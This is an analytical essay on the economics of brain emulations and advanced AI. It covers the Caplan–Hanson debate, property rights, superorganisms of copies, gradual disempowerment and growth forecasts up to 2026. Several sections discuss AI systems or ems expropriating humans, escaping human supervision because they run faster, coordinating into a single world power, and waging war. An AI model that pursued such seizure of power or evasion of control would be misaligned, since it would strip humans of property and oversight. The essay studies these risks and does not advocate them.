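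### Would owners copy the most docile minds?

Caplan's main objection in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* is about which people would be copied. He asks why employers wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics who have little personal life and serve without complaint. If the people copied are very unusual, many of the predictions Hanson bases on ordinary human behaviour fail.

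Caplan (2016) argues that most ems would in effect be slaves, because most people would not see them as human and so the law wouldn't protect them. The first owners would control whom they copied and the conditions the copies woke up in. Owners of human slaves have sometimes offered rewards because they didn't know how much each slave could do. An owner of ems could find out by making a few dozen copies, threatening them with death and recording their output. Every later copy would then have to match that output or suffer. Caplan expects docile minds to be more profitable still, because owners wouldn't have to spend money frightening them into obedience.

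In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that threats of pain seem to work only for routine physical labour. He says employers who want creativity or initiative use other incentives, and that nobody motivates the world's few hundred most productive people with torture. Caplan objects that this evidence comes from workers who are free to quit. He points to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit and built a bomb quickly while fearing execution. He concedes that slaves in Soviet and Nazi camps usually produced little, but thinks the camps existed mainly to crush enemies.

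In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson reviews the economics of slavery and finds that owners usually gave slaves in complex jobs more freedom and a share of their earnings. Most em jobs would be complex, and he thinks debt would let investors recover their money without reducing motivation as slavery does. He found no data on whether docile slaves were worth more. Personality research links docility to agreeableness, which helps in most jobs, but more strongly to neuroticism, which hurts. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, Hansen (2016) responded that parts of this quick review were wrong and others open to dispute.

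The first ems might also have some bargaining power. Because the first scans would destroy the brain, the first people scanned would be either volunteers who expected decent treatment or murder victims, as Hanson points out in *Caplan Debate Status*. This is a good argument about the first copies, but it is weaker for the billionth, whose owner may never have met the volunteer.

Ems run so fast that humans would find it harder to control them directly. A commenter on Caplan's post calculated that an owner who inspected the workers once a day would leave them alone for three or four years of their own time. Most supervisors would therefore have to be ems too, and they might sympathise with the workers.

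Neither economist has evidence from workers who can be copied. Caplan is right that owners could select far more strictly than any employer today, and that studies of free workers may not apply to minds that can't leave. But his case that the most docile workers would also be the most productive is weak. One weapons project doesn't show that fear improves complex work in general, and Soviet scientists did not lack personalities.

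### The five-page test

Caplan estimated that if employers would copy docile people and enslave them, at least 90% of the details in *The Age of Em* are wrong. Hanson thought docility mattered little for most of the book and challenged him to check five random pages. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan picked random pages from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology and concluded that Hanson was "only 80% wrong".

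Caplan agreed that productive em firms would quickly displace others, and that people without assets or help would probably starve. He rejected Hanson's prediction of large em cities and most of his claims about clans and personal identity. He argued that docile copies would belong to their owners' teams and have little need for clans.

In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted the verdicts again. He excluded four of the 23 passages because Caplan had misread them, disputed a word or given no verdict. Caplan had accepted seven of the other 19, so he judged Hanson wrong on 12, or 63%. Six of those 12 disagreements came from the assumption that ems would be robot-like. Without it, Hanson would be wrong about six of the 19, or just under a third.

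Nobody can check the predictions, so the test measures only how far two economists agree. Its 19 passages are also too few to distinguish a book that is 63% wrong from one that is 80% wrong. But the test shows which predictions depend on em psychology. Under Caplan's assumption, much of Hanson's sociology no longer holds, while his account of competition between firms stays mostly intact.

If Caplan is right that copies are owned software with no wages or wants, Hanson's reasoning about pay still applies to the price of renting a copy, because it doesn't depend on the workers' legal status. A person who does the same job still can't charge more than that. The number of copies also grows whether or not they want descendants, because their owners profit from adding more. The claim about living standards no longer applies, because a program without experiences has no standard of living.

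Competition also limits what owners could gain from slavery. If a free em earned 0.1% more than its running costs, as one commenter on Hanson's review imagined, an owner who spent that 0.1% on monitoring would gain nothing by enslaving it. The models' results for growth and human wages therefore hardly depend on how docile ems would be. But their docility would affect how an enormous number of minds live, if ems are conscious. Caplan thinks they wouldn't be, so he considers his own scenario a great outcome.

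### How many copies?

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts about digital minds, which are computer systems that have subjective experiences. They asked how long after the first digital mind it would take for the combined welfare capacity of such systems to match that of various numbers of people. Welfare capacity is the ability to be benefited or harmed, so one system with unusually intense experiences could count as many people. The questions assumed that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040.

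| Combined welfare capacity | Median time after the first digital mind | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 year | – |
| 1 million humans | 2 years | about 5 weeks |
| 1 billion humans | 5 years | about 4 months |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 years | about 6 months |

The doubling times, calculated from the medians, suggest that the typical respondent expected very fast growth that slows as numbers rise. A minority expected far slower growth or none. Even excluding those who answered "never", the average time to reach a billion humans was 89 years. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who think digital minds are likely or important.

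Respondents expected fast growth mainly because the computers used to train the first digital mind could immediately run many copies of it. Some thought digital minds might want to reproduce, or that people might create happy ones for ethical reasons. One respondent calculated that if a digital mind needs $10^{15}$ operations per second, a trillion of them would need $10^{27}$ operations per second, a million times Restrepo's figure for the world's current computing capacity. Running a trillion minds within ten years would therefore require large improvements in both chips and software.

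Other respondents named limits that could stop the growth before resources ran short. Governments might ban digital minds or restrict how many a company could make, and people might refuse to create a population that mattered more morally than humanity. Demand for digital minds is another limit, because employers pay for work and may not care whether the worker has experiences. Epoch AI estimates that memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million copies of a leading AI model at once, or billions of copies of efficient open models. If those systems have no experiences, copied workers could outnumber humans without any digital minds existing.

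## Do property rights and separate competing agents survive?

If copyable workers push human pay down towards the cost of running a copy, most people will need income from their own capital or a share of someone else's. Hanson's predictions about human wealth therefore assume that owners keep their property even when they no longer do useful work. His predictions about pay and population assume that many separate agents compete at market prices. Neither assumption follows from the equations of growth theory.

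### People as retirees

In *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares people in a machine economy to retirees who move abroad. Someone choosing a country to retire to would care about low prices and safety from theft, and much less about whether the locals shared their values. Hanson would choose future robots on the same grounds. He argues that if robots settle disputes with people under the same law they use among themselves, people could live comfortably on their savings in whatever "weird world" the robots create.

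*The Age of Em* applies the idea to emulations (ems), in a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib. Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that humans will become the retirees of the em world. Ems may be reluctant to take human property if both groups depend on the same or closely connected legal, financial and political systems, and if ems keep many direct social ties to humans. The legal connection would probably last longer than the social one, because an em that runs a thousand times faster than a human friend would experience the friend's one-minute reply as a wait of almost 17 hours.

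People wouldn't need to own much. If a family's savings kept pace with output in Hanson's 1998 model, they would grow 90-fold in ten years. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson argues that modest savings today could support many descendants if property rights are secure in the future, and notes that war and theft have become much rarer over the last few centuries. But that decline happened among people who needed one another's work.

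### Half a per cent per generation

Caplan replied that ems live through millennia in one human year, which gives them many chances to change their minds. Suppose each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, meaning that it takes human property by force or decree. Caplan puts the resulting chance per human year at around 40%. If the chance in each generation is $p$ and there are $n$ generations, the chance that at least one of them does it is

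$$1-(1-p)^{n}$$

With $p=0.005$ and $n=100$, this comes to 39%. Caplan's figure therefore implies about 100 generations a year, or 3,000 years of experience at thirty years per generation. Over the two years that the em era might last, the chance would be 63%.

A half per cent chance of expropriation per generation is low. It means one expropriation in 200 generations on average, which for humans would span more than all of written history. The yearly total, however, depends heavily on what one counts and on whether the risks are independent.

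| Assumption | Chance of expropriation in one calendar year |
|---|---|
| 0.5% in each of 100 generations | 39% |
| 0.5% per thirty years of experience, for ems at 1,000 times human speed | 15% |
| 0.5% each time the economy doubles, once a month | 6% |
| 0.05% in each of 100 generations | 5% |
| One em society in ten is hostile, with a 5% risk in each of 100 generations, and the rest are safe | 10% |

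Generations are the right unit if each one brings new loyalties. That may not happen among ems, because an employer can keep restoring the same trained mind from a saved copy. If the danger comes from economic upheaval, doublings of the economy are a better unit.

Caplan also assumes that the risk in each generation is independent of what happened in earlier ones. But much of the risk may depend on what kind of society the ems build at the start. In the last row of the table, the average risk in the first generation is still 0.5%, but the total risk is far lower, because a society that gets through its early generations peacefully is probably one of the safe ones.

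The ems' motive to take human capital would also weaken as the human share shrank. If humans owned 90% of all capital, taking it would make the ems ten times richer, but if humans owned 1%, taking it would make them only about 1% richer.

Hanson didn't dispute the arithmetic. He answered that a reasonable hope is quite different from "don't worry" and that he could offer few guarantees. Caplan told him to forget guarantees. He said that, on Hanson's own account, humans are likely to be wiped out a year into the age of em, and asked what was wrong with that argument.

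"Likely" is too strong for a 40% chance based on an invented input. But Caplan has found a real weakness. If ems think a thousand times faster than people, and the risk depends on how much thinking they do, their legal system must be a thousand times safer per year of em experience to protect humans as well as a human legal system would.

As a safeguard, Hanson suggests in *Chalmers Reply #2* that older generations could pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to preserve particular loyalties. He thinks this would be much easier than proving that AI systems and all their successors will keep certain values. But at 100 generations a year, human owners would have to renew the contract every three or four days. They would need em agents to do it for them, and would then have to worry about those agents' loyalty.

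### Would it pay to rob people who do nothing?

*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* explains that, at first glance, anyone with the power to take a person's property gains by doing so if the property is worth more than the cost of stealing it plus whatever the owner would have produced with it. If the owner would produce nothing, only the cost of stealing deters the theft.

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, argues in *The case for AI property rights* that seizing property would do great economic damage. Property in Alaska is worth roughly a trillion dollars, and the other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it. Assadi says the main reason they don't is that everyone else would fear being next and stop working and investing. He would let AI systems own property and earn wages, so that they would have the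 same reason to keep property safe.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi cites the Bolsheviks' attempt to abolish most private property after 1917. Industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, as Assadi acknowledges in his essay, and the Bolsheviks were taking property from people whose work they needed. The United States took the Cherokees' land in the 1830s without a similar collapse, though Assadi argues that the seizure made other tribes distrust American promises, which prolonged costly wars.

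The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why AI systems couldn't distinguish between owners who do useful work and owners who don't. Assadi answered that every AI may eventually stop doing useful work. If there are weak, medium and strong AI systems, the weak ones will become obsolete as the technology improves and will then live on their savings, as humans do. They would therefore be foolish to help establish a rule that lets strong systems take property from owners who do no useful work.

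This answer is clever, but it works only if AI progress continues and old systems remain hard to upgrade. An AI that can keep improving itself has little reason to expect to retire as people do. Filan thought AI systems would be easier to upgrade than people, since engineers can inspect and alter them directly. Assadi replied that people might become upgradeable too, for example as emulations.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also favour rights for AI, because they think existing law would make conflict between humans and AI worse. Their proposal assumes that AI systems will still want to buy human labour. Assadi's proposal doesn't assume this, so it is more relevant to full automation.

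But Assadi says his argument fails if one AI becomes powerful enough to ignore everyone else, or if AI systems coordinate so well that they no longer need property rights among themselves. He puts the chance of a software-driven intelligence explosion at 5–10%, well below many AI researchers' estimates. His hopes for human property therefore depend on the other assumption, that many agents stay separate.

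### Groups of copies that act as one

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) argues that competition could end the separation between agents, because it would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

Their main advantage is that they can delete workers freely. People work much better at some moments than at others. A superorganism could save a worker at its peak, make a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The superorganism could also test training methods on thousands or millions of copies and keep only the best. Regular deletion would keep members loyal too, because no copy would live long enough for experience to change its values.

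An em that cared mainly about its own survival would resist all this, but Shulman thinks some people already hold beliefs that would let them accept it. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Caplan expected owners to pick docile minds, whereas in Shulman's account market competition selects among ems even if nobody owns them. When wages only just cover the rent on hardware, a group with a modest advantage can outbid everyone else for computers, and self-concerned ems can no longer afford to run.

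A superorganism could also keep prices above its own costs. Suppose hardware costs a dollar an hour, an ordinary em does one unit of work in that time, and a superorganism's members each do three. As long as ordinary ems still supply part of the market, a unit of work sells for a dollar, and each member makes a profit of two dollars an hour. If the members multiplied until they undercut one another, the price would fall to 33 cents and the profit would disappear. A company that sold highly trained ems to many owners would need patents or copyright to prevent this, and buyers would have a strong incentive to make illegal copies. A superorganism would not need that legal protection, because its members would agree not to make the extra copies.

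In this example, a human can't charge more than a dollar for a unit of work, so the prediction about human wages holds. But copying stops before profits reach zero, and the group keeps those profits. If it drove out all its rivals, it could charge the human owners of land and factories far more than its running costs.

Governments might ban such groups, but Shulman expects international competition to undermine the bans. If two equally large economies doubled every four and five weeks, the faster one would be six times as large as the other after a year. He also thinks superorganisms would be more willing to go to war. A nuclear exchange that killed nine-tenths of the attacker's population would be a disaster for individuals, but a superorganism could replace its dead as soon as it had the hardware.

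Rival superorganisms might avoid war by merging. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would check for treaty breaches and then be reset to a saved state so that they couldn't pass on secrets. If such treaties covered the whole world, they would create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single power able to control competition everywhere. The number of copies would then depend on what that power wanted.

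### Hanson on the price of loyalty

Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that Shulman underestimates the drawbacks of keeping values shared. Successful organisms and organisations share values closely on a small scale, as in one brain or team, but much less across a species or nation. As the parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values can drift apart. Deleting copies prevents the drift but destroys what the copies have learned. There may be no easy way to merge ems specialised in different jobs, so a group that keeps returning to one saved mind could lose in every job to specialists.

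Hanson also thinks that property, contracts and trade would achieve most of the same gains more cheaply. An em doesn't need to be devoted to a larger cause to agree, before it is copied, that each copy will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. He concedes that copies of one highly trained worker could cooperate somewhat more easily, and he expects this to produce somewhat larger organisations, but not one that runs the world.

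Hanson's reply is convincing about a single global superorganism but less so about prices. *Book Review* (Alexander, 2016) quotes his description of copy clans as natural units for "finance, reproduction, legal, liability, and political representation". Such a clan could limit its own numbers without self-sacrifice by any member. Competition from the next-best clan is the main limit on its prices. If the second-best clan of plumbers does 90% as much work per hour of computing, the best clan can charge about 11% more than its running costs before customers switch. But if most wages go to copies of about 1,000 people, as Hanson expects, some occupations might have only one or two serious suppliers. Pay would stay near running costs only where several good clans competed and didn't collude.

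### An economy without customers

Scott Alexander, who wrote that review, thinks competition could continue but stop serving anyone. In *Ascended Economy?*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, he imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots, because each change raises profits. An automated investment fund buys its shares. Eventually its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. An economy made up entirely of such companies would quickly build mines, railways and robots, but none of them would satisfy a human want.

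In his simplest example, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses the robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other forever and fill the universe with steel and robots.

Alexander raises a strong objection to his own idea. Every company begins with human investors and customers, or with other companies that have them, so nobody has a reason to pay for a closed loop. Loops might arise by accident, or through long chains of companies in which each one slightly misjudges what the next wants. A rich person might set up an automated charity for mathematical research, but Alexander argues that if it held only 0.1% of the money, the other 99.9% would still serve people.

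That last argument is incomplete because shares of wealth change. Suppose the charity reinvests everything and grows by 50% a year, while people spend part of their income, so their wealth grows by 40%. If the charity starts with 0.1% of all wealth, it owns half after about 100 years. If human wealth grows by only 20% a year, this takes 31 years. The science foundation that Kulveit imagined could outgrow human owners in the same way.

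Alexander presents this future as the result of Hanson's assumptions if the workers aren't human-like. He doesn't expect it himself, because he thinks superintelligence would emerge in a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

### Losing influence without losing property

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if no AI system seeks power. Economies and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can function without human work. In the US, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Once AI does this work, a government loses much less by ignoring its citizens.

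Oil states offer a partial precedent. Governments that rely on oil revenue don't need to tax their citizens much, and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies and staffed its police and army with AI systems might behave similarly.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may become richer while their influence shrinks. In the absolute case, they struggle to afford necessities in a booming economy, because AI companies outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. A household whose income triples while food and energy prices rise sixfold can buy only half as much food and energy as before, even though nobody has taken its property.

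Obvious remedies can also shift the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on the state even though it no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

When Hanson wrote in 2016 that humans would be marginalised in the em economy, Caplan replied that they would be fabulously rich and ultimately in charge. He asked whether anyone pities General Motors' majority shareholders for not assembling cars themselves. But shareholders control a company because courts and police enforce their rights, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of that enforcement too.

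Relative disempowerment isn't necessarily a disaster. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a peaceful version in which humans lose much of their share of wealth, status and decision-making without violence and without losing all their rights. Human income could keep rising throughout.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. The scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that would slow its growth, and their societies move towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and the expectation of powerful AI could likewise set off political upheaval before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity.

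Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies and states that resist AI to lose out to those that don't. Jedlička's criticism is still a good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth or inevitable, though it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Strikes and mass protest work best while employers and governments still need people, so their success would depend heavily on timing.

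### If owners keep everything

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that if property stays secure and machines can do all work, nearly all income would go to owners of capital, and ownership would become ever more concentrated.

Full automation removes the shortage of workers that now holds down the return on extra capital. Families that save more, or that can invest in fast-growing private companies, then pull further ahead every year.

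Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. It is above 0.9 for shares, which should gain more from automation than ordinary houses do. About 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might reach 0.95 even if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

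They recommend a progressive tax on capital, which they think countries would have to coordinate. If capital earns 5% a year and its owners send all new investment to a country with lower taxes, that country has twice as much capital as the one they left after about a decade. At a return of 100% a year, this takes at most a year.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates the claim that labour's share of income goes to zero from the claim that only a global capital tax could then prevent extreme inequality. The second claim needs more assumptions, such as that differences in saving and returns persist for generations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that debates like this one often rest on unstated and sometimes false assumptions.

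Trammell and Patel discuss whether democracy would last. In response to the argument that people lose political power when their labour loses its value, they point out that power can also come from the ability to destroy. If many people can do serious damage, the rich have a reason to share. That threat might persuade the rich to pay, but it is a dangerous basis for a constitution, and it wouldn't work against a government whose machines could prevent any attack.

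The essay is best read as a prediction about how people would divide their wealth among themselves if they still had it, and it can't show that they would.

### Human income and total output

Investment is also spending, so output doesn't have to collapse if nobody earns enough to buy it, contrary to what a commenter on Caplan's post argued. A company that buys chips to run more AI workers creates demand for chips and electricity whether or not a person ever consumes the result. Predictions about total output can therefore hold despite some failures that would make predictions about human income wrong.

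| What fails | Human income | Output and demand for energy and chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ems or AI systems seize human property | Falls to whatever the new owners choose to give | Can keep growing if the new owners still trust one another enough to invest |
| A few groups of copies control most labour | Owners of other capital lose income to those groups | Probably grow more slowly, because the groups limit copying |
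| A single power ends competition | Depends on what that power wants | Depend on what that power wants |
| Companies stop serving human wants | Shrinks as a share, and may fall in absolute terms | Keep growing, perhaps faster, because owners consume less |
| People keep their property but lose political influence | May rise for years, until taxes, laws or prices turn against them | Keep growing |

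Secure human control could slow growth. Another commenter asked why human owners would let so many resources go into making more ems. If the number of machines would double every year when owners reinvested all the output, it would grow by only 50% a year when they spent half the output on themselves. The fastest growth in these models therefore requires owners who spend very little on themselves, and AI owners might spend less than human ones.

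## How the predictions compare with events up to 2026

In 1998, Hanson published two very different dates for the start of much faster growth. In June, he wrote in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* that historical trends pointed to a fast-growth mode in roughly another century and a half. Three months later, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* cited a projection with a median date of about 2025 for a shift to output doubling every one to two years.

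The early date has passed without any such shift, which would have meant growth of 41% to 100% a year. World output is growing by about 3% a year. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives an annual growth rate of 4.3% for the third quarter and 2.2% for the second. These rates show how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted all year. Output rose by about 1% in the third quarter, and at that pace it would take 16 years to double. Quarterly rates have ranged from 0.1% to 4.3% since the start of 2025, as Brown reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) for Axios.

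### What the missed date counts against

A median date implies a 50% chance that the event will come later, so missing it by a year or two is not a large error. If one forecaster gave a 50% chance of the shift by now and another gave almost none, the absence of a shift favours the second by about two to one, which is modest evidence.

The record up to 2026 is even weaker evidence about how machine workers would affect growth. Hanson noted that 2025 was also roughly when, on hardware trends, computers as powerful as a human brain would become cheap. That projection was fairly accurate. A leading AI chip now performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second, the low end of the range that Restrepo gives for the brain. But growth of 45% a year in Hanson's model requires computers that can do nearly every human job. They can't yet, so the model's central prediction remains untested.

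The growth curves behind the date have had a better test. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson fitted them to data up to 2000, and they imply how fast the ordinary economy should have grown since. In the version he preferred, growth is a weighted average of the rates of the old farming mode and the new industrial one, with equal weights in 2020. This implies growth of about 5.0% a year in 2000 and 5.7% in 2026, which would have quadrupled world output over that period. His other version, the sum of exponentials, implies slightly more than a tripling. Actual output has grown by a factor of about 2.2 to 2.5.

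Hanson trusted his growth rates more than his dates, but since 2000 the growth rates have been wrong too, with both versions predicting faster growth than occurred. The essay *Hyperbolic growth* lists a doubling of the world economy that took 15 years and ended in 1975, then one that took 20 years, then one that was taking even longer. *Phase transitions and AGI* argues that even if history is a sequence of growth modes, there is extremely little information about the time between transitions.

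The later of Hanson's dates can't be checked until the 2150s, but the trend behind it can be checked sooner. His June essay compares the growth rate of total output with the rate of return that investors demand, which he takes to be 3% plus the growth rate of consumption per person. Very fast growth becomes possible as the growth rate approaches the rate of return. By his estimates, the growth rate was 13% of the rate of return in 1750, 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. At the average pace from 1905 to 1995, it would take another 160 years to reach 100%.

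With output now growing by 3% and population by a little under 1%, the figure is just under 60%. It has fallen since 1995 because population growth slowed. Both of Hanson's extrapolations have done badly, but his explanation in the June essay of why a single new technology spreads slowly has held up.

Older extrapolations did worse. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in *Science* in 1960 by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, fitted a hyperbola to world population and predicted that the population would become infinite on that date. It was about 8.3 billion.

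### One formula, two answers ten times apart

Most economists who forecast the effects of AI over the next decade don't extrapolate growth curves. They estimate which tasks AI will do and how much money it will save. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two influential examples from 2024, one by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both papers use the same formula for the gain in total factor productivity:

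$$\text{gain} = \text{exposed tasks} \times \text{share worth automating} \times \text{cost saving} \times \text{labour share}$$

The formula applies Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If tasks that account for 4% of all spending become a quarter cheaper, the economy as a whole can produce the same things for about 1% less. The formula includes the labour share because the savings in these studies are on labour.

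| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour share in exposed tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

No input differs by more than a factor of three, but the four ratios (3.0, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07) multiply to about ten. Two economists could therefore disagree only moderately about each question and still reach totals that imply different policies.

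AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* explains why Acemoglu's inputs are low. AI learns quickly when the result is easy to check, but it's hard to check whether a doctor diagnosed a cough correctly or a manager hired the right person. Without a clear measure of success, AI can only imitate average human performance. Acemoglu therefore expects AI to affect only about 5% of output in the next decade, and displaced workers to move to tasks where AI contributes little.

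The formula itself also keeps the estimates small. It is accurate only for modest changes, and it leaves out the extra machines that people buy when machines become more useful. If AI did every task at no cost, the formula would still give a gain of only about 55%, the labour share, although output in that economy could grow enormously. Acemoglu assumed that AI would have limited ability and spread slowly, so his result is a reasonable estimate for that case but not evidence that a more capable AI would have small effects.

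### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude, published three scenarios for the American economy by Korinek and colleagues, built on a larger model that includes investment and unemployment. Korinek leads Anthropic's economic studies of transformative AI, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). The paper states that the views are the authors' own, but Anthropic sells AI and benefits if people expect it to be important.

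The scenarios differ in how many tasks AI can do, how often people use it for them, how much it saves, and how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59% | 56% | 45% |
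| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, 18% of office and professional workers are unemployed, and wages in those occupations are 11.5% lower than without AI. Wages in all other occupations are 34% higher, because AI does not do their tasks and makes everything else more plentiful. Total labour income is almost the same as without AI, so practically the whole gain goes to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare together, would restore the lost income of office and professional workers.

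The average wage depends on how easily the economy can add capital. With the preferred estimate, the wage ends up 9.7% above its path without AI. If investors supply new capital less readily, it ends up 9.2% below that path, because machines become scarce and their owners can charge more for them.

The 15% growth in this scenario comes from AI spreading through existing office work, together with a capital stock 56% larger. It doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Automated research adds almost nothing by 2030 because the model assumes that research still depends on physical tasks. The model also leaves out the feedback that could make growth explode. The 15% isn't a growth explosion either, because it is the rate on the steep part of an S-shaped curve for AI's share of work, which levels off once AI does all cognitive tasks.

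Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say they are not predictions. News reports have sometimes left out that qualification. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports a claim by Jack Clark of Anthropic about "singularity-like conditions", and the $44 trillion in its headline is about the same as American output in the extreme scenario.

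The best way to judge the scenarios is to track how much work AI does. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026, AI could help with 14% of the economy's tasks and people used it for about a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all work. That share would have to multiply by 2.4 every year until 2030 to reach the extreme scenario, by 1.85 to reach the substantial one, and by 1.35 to reach the modest one. All three scenarios start from the same mid-2026 figures and separate mainly after 2027, so economic data cannot yet show which is most accurate.

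### The case for 4% to 5%

Moll and Imas don't present their baseline of 4% to 5% annual growth as a forecast or a ceiling. They accept that textbook growth models can produce an explosion once machines replace labour. Their objection is that several further assumptions would all have to hold in practice:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending mostly on things that machines can produce, and not on goods that need human contact or scarce materials.
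- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- Automated research makes technology improve explosively.

They also suggest thinking first about how rich people will be, and then about growth rates. Growth of only 4.7% a year would double an economy in 15 years, which sounds like a great change. Growth of 16.6% a year would make it ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30.

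The exercise is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it shows that double-digit growth would be surprising, not that it is impossible. A year of such growth doesn't require all five assumptions to hold, since the extreme scenario produces one without explosive progress in technology. Fast automation and continued spending on automated goods seem much more important, and the historical evidence supports Moll and Imas on both.

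They have also bet that American output per person won't rise by 15% or more in any year through 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against such a rise, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). At those odds, betting on such a rise makes money on average if its probability is above 20%. In the extreme scenario, output per person would grow by about 16% in the year before 2030, slightly more than the 15% needed to win that bet.

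Cunningham's draft essay *Taking AGI Literally* makes a stronger assumption, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do every human task, including physical ones through robots. If there were 100 million AGI workers in 2030 and their number doubled every year, Cunningham says, output would rise by a third each year. Under the standard equation with a labour share of two-thirds, doubling all labour would raise output by 59%. Cunningham's figure is about right for the early years, when people would still be a large part of the workforce.

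His most interesting point is his reply to the argument that slow adoption will keep growth low. Suppose that potential output doubles every year but the economy closes only 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output each year (a half-life of twenty years). Actual output would then grow by about 3.5% in the first year, 10% in the second, 21% in the third, 37% in the fourth and 56% in the fifth. Slow adoption keeps growth low when the technology is fixed, but not for long when potential output keeps doubling.

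The calculation doesn't refute Moll and Imas, because it assumes machines that can do everything and enough capital for them to work with. Cunningham suspects that economists who expect modest growth either mean something weaker by AGI or think it is far away. He says he would like to understand why they are confident that it is far away.

### Why capability has outrun output

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had succeeded on 41.3%. US economic growth stayed within its usual range over the same year.

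These facts are consistent if businesses have to check an agent's work and have a person redo every failure. Suppose checking a project costs a fifth as much as having a person do it. Excluding the cost of the agent itself, a project would then cost 118% of the human price at the earlier success rate of 2.5%, and 79% at the later rate of 41.3%. If checking cost half as much as the work, the agent would not be worth using even at the later rate. In general, using an agent saves money only when its success rate is higher than the cost of checking as a share of the human price. A large improvement in the success rate can therefore have no economic effect if the rate remains below that level.

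Acemoglu made a similar complaint in August, saying that AI needs "a lot of detailed babysitting" and that there is little evidence of wide adoption outside coding (Fortune, 2026). Employment in customer service, which many people expected AI to reduce early, had barely changed.

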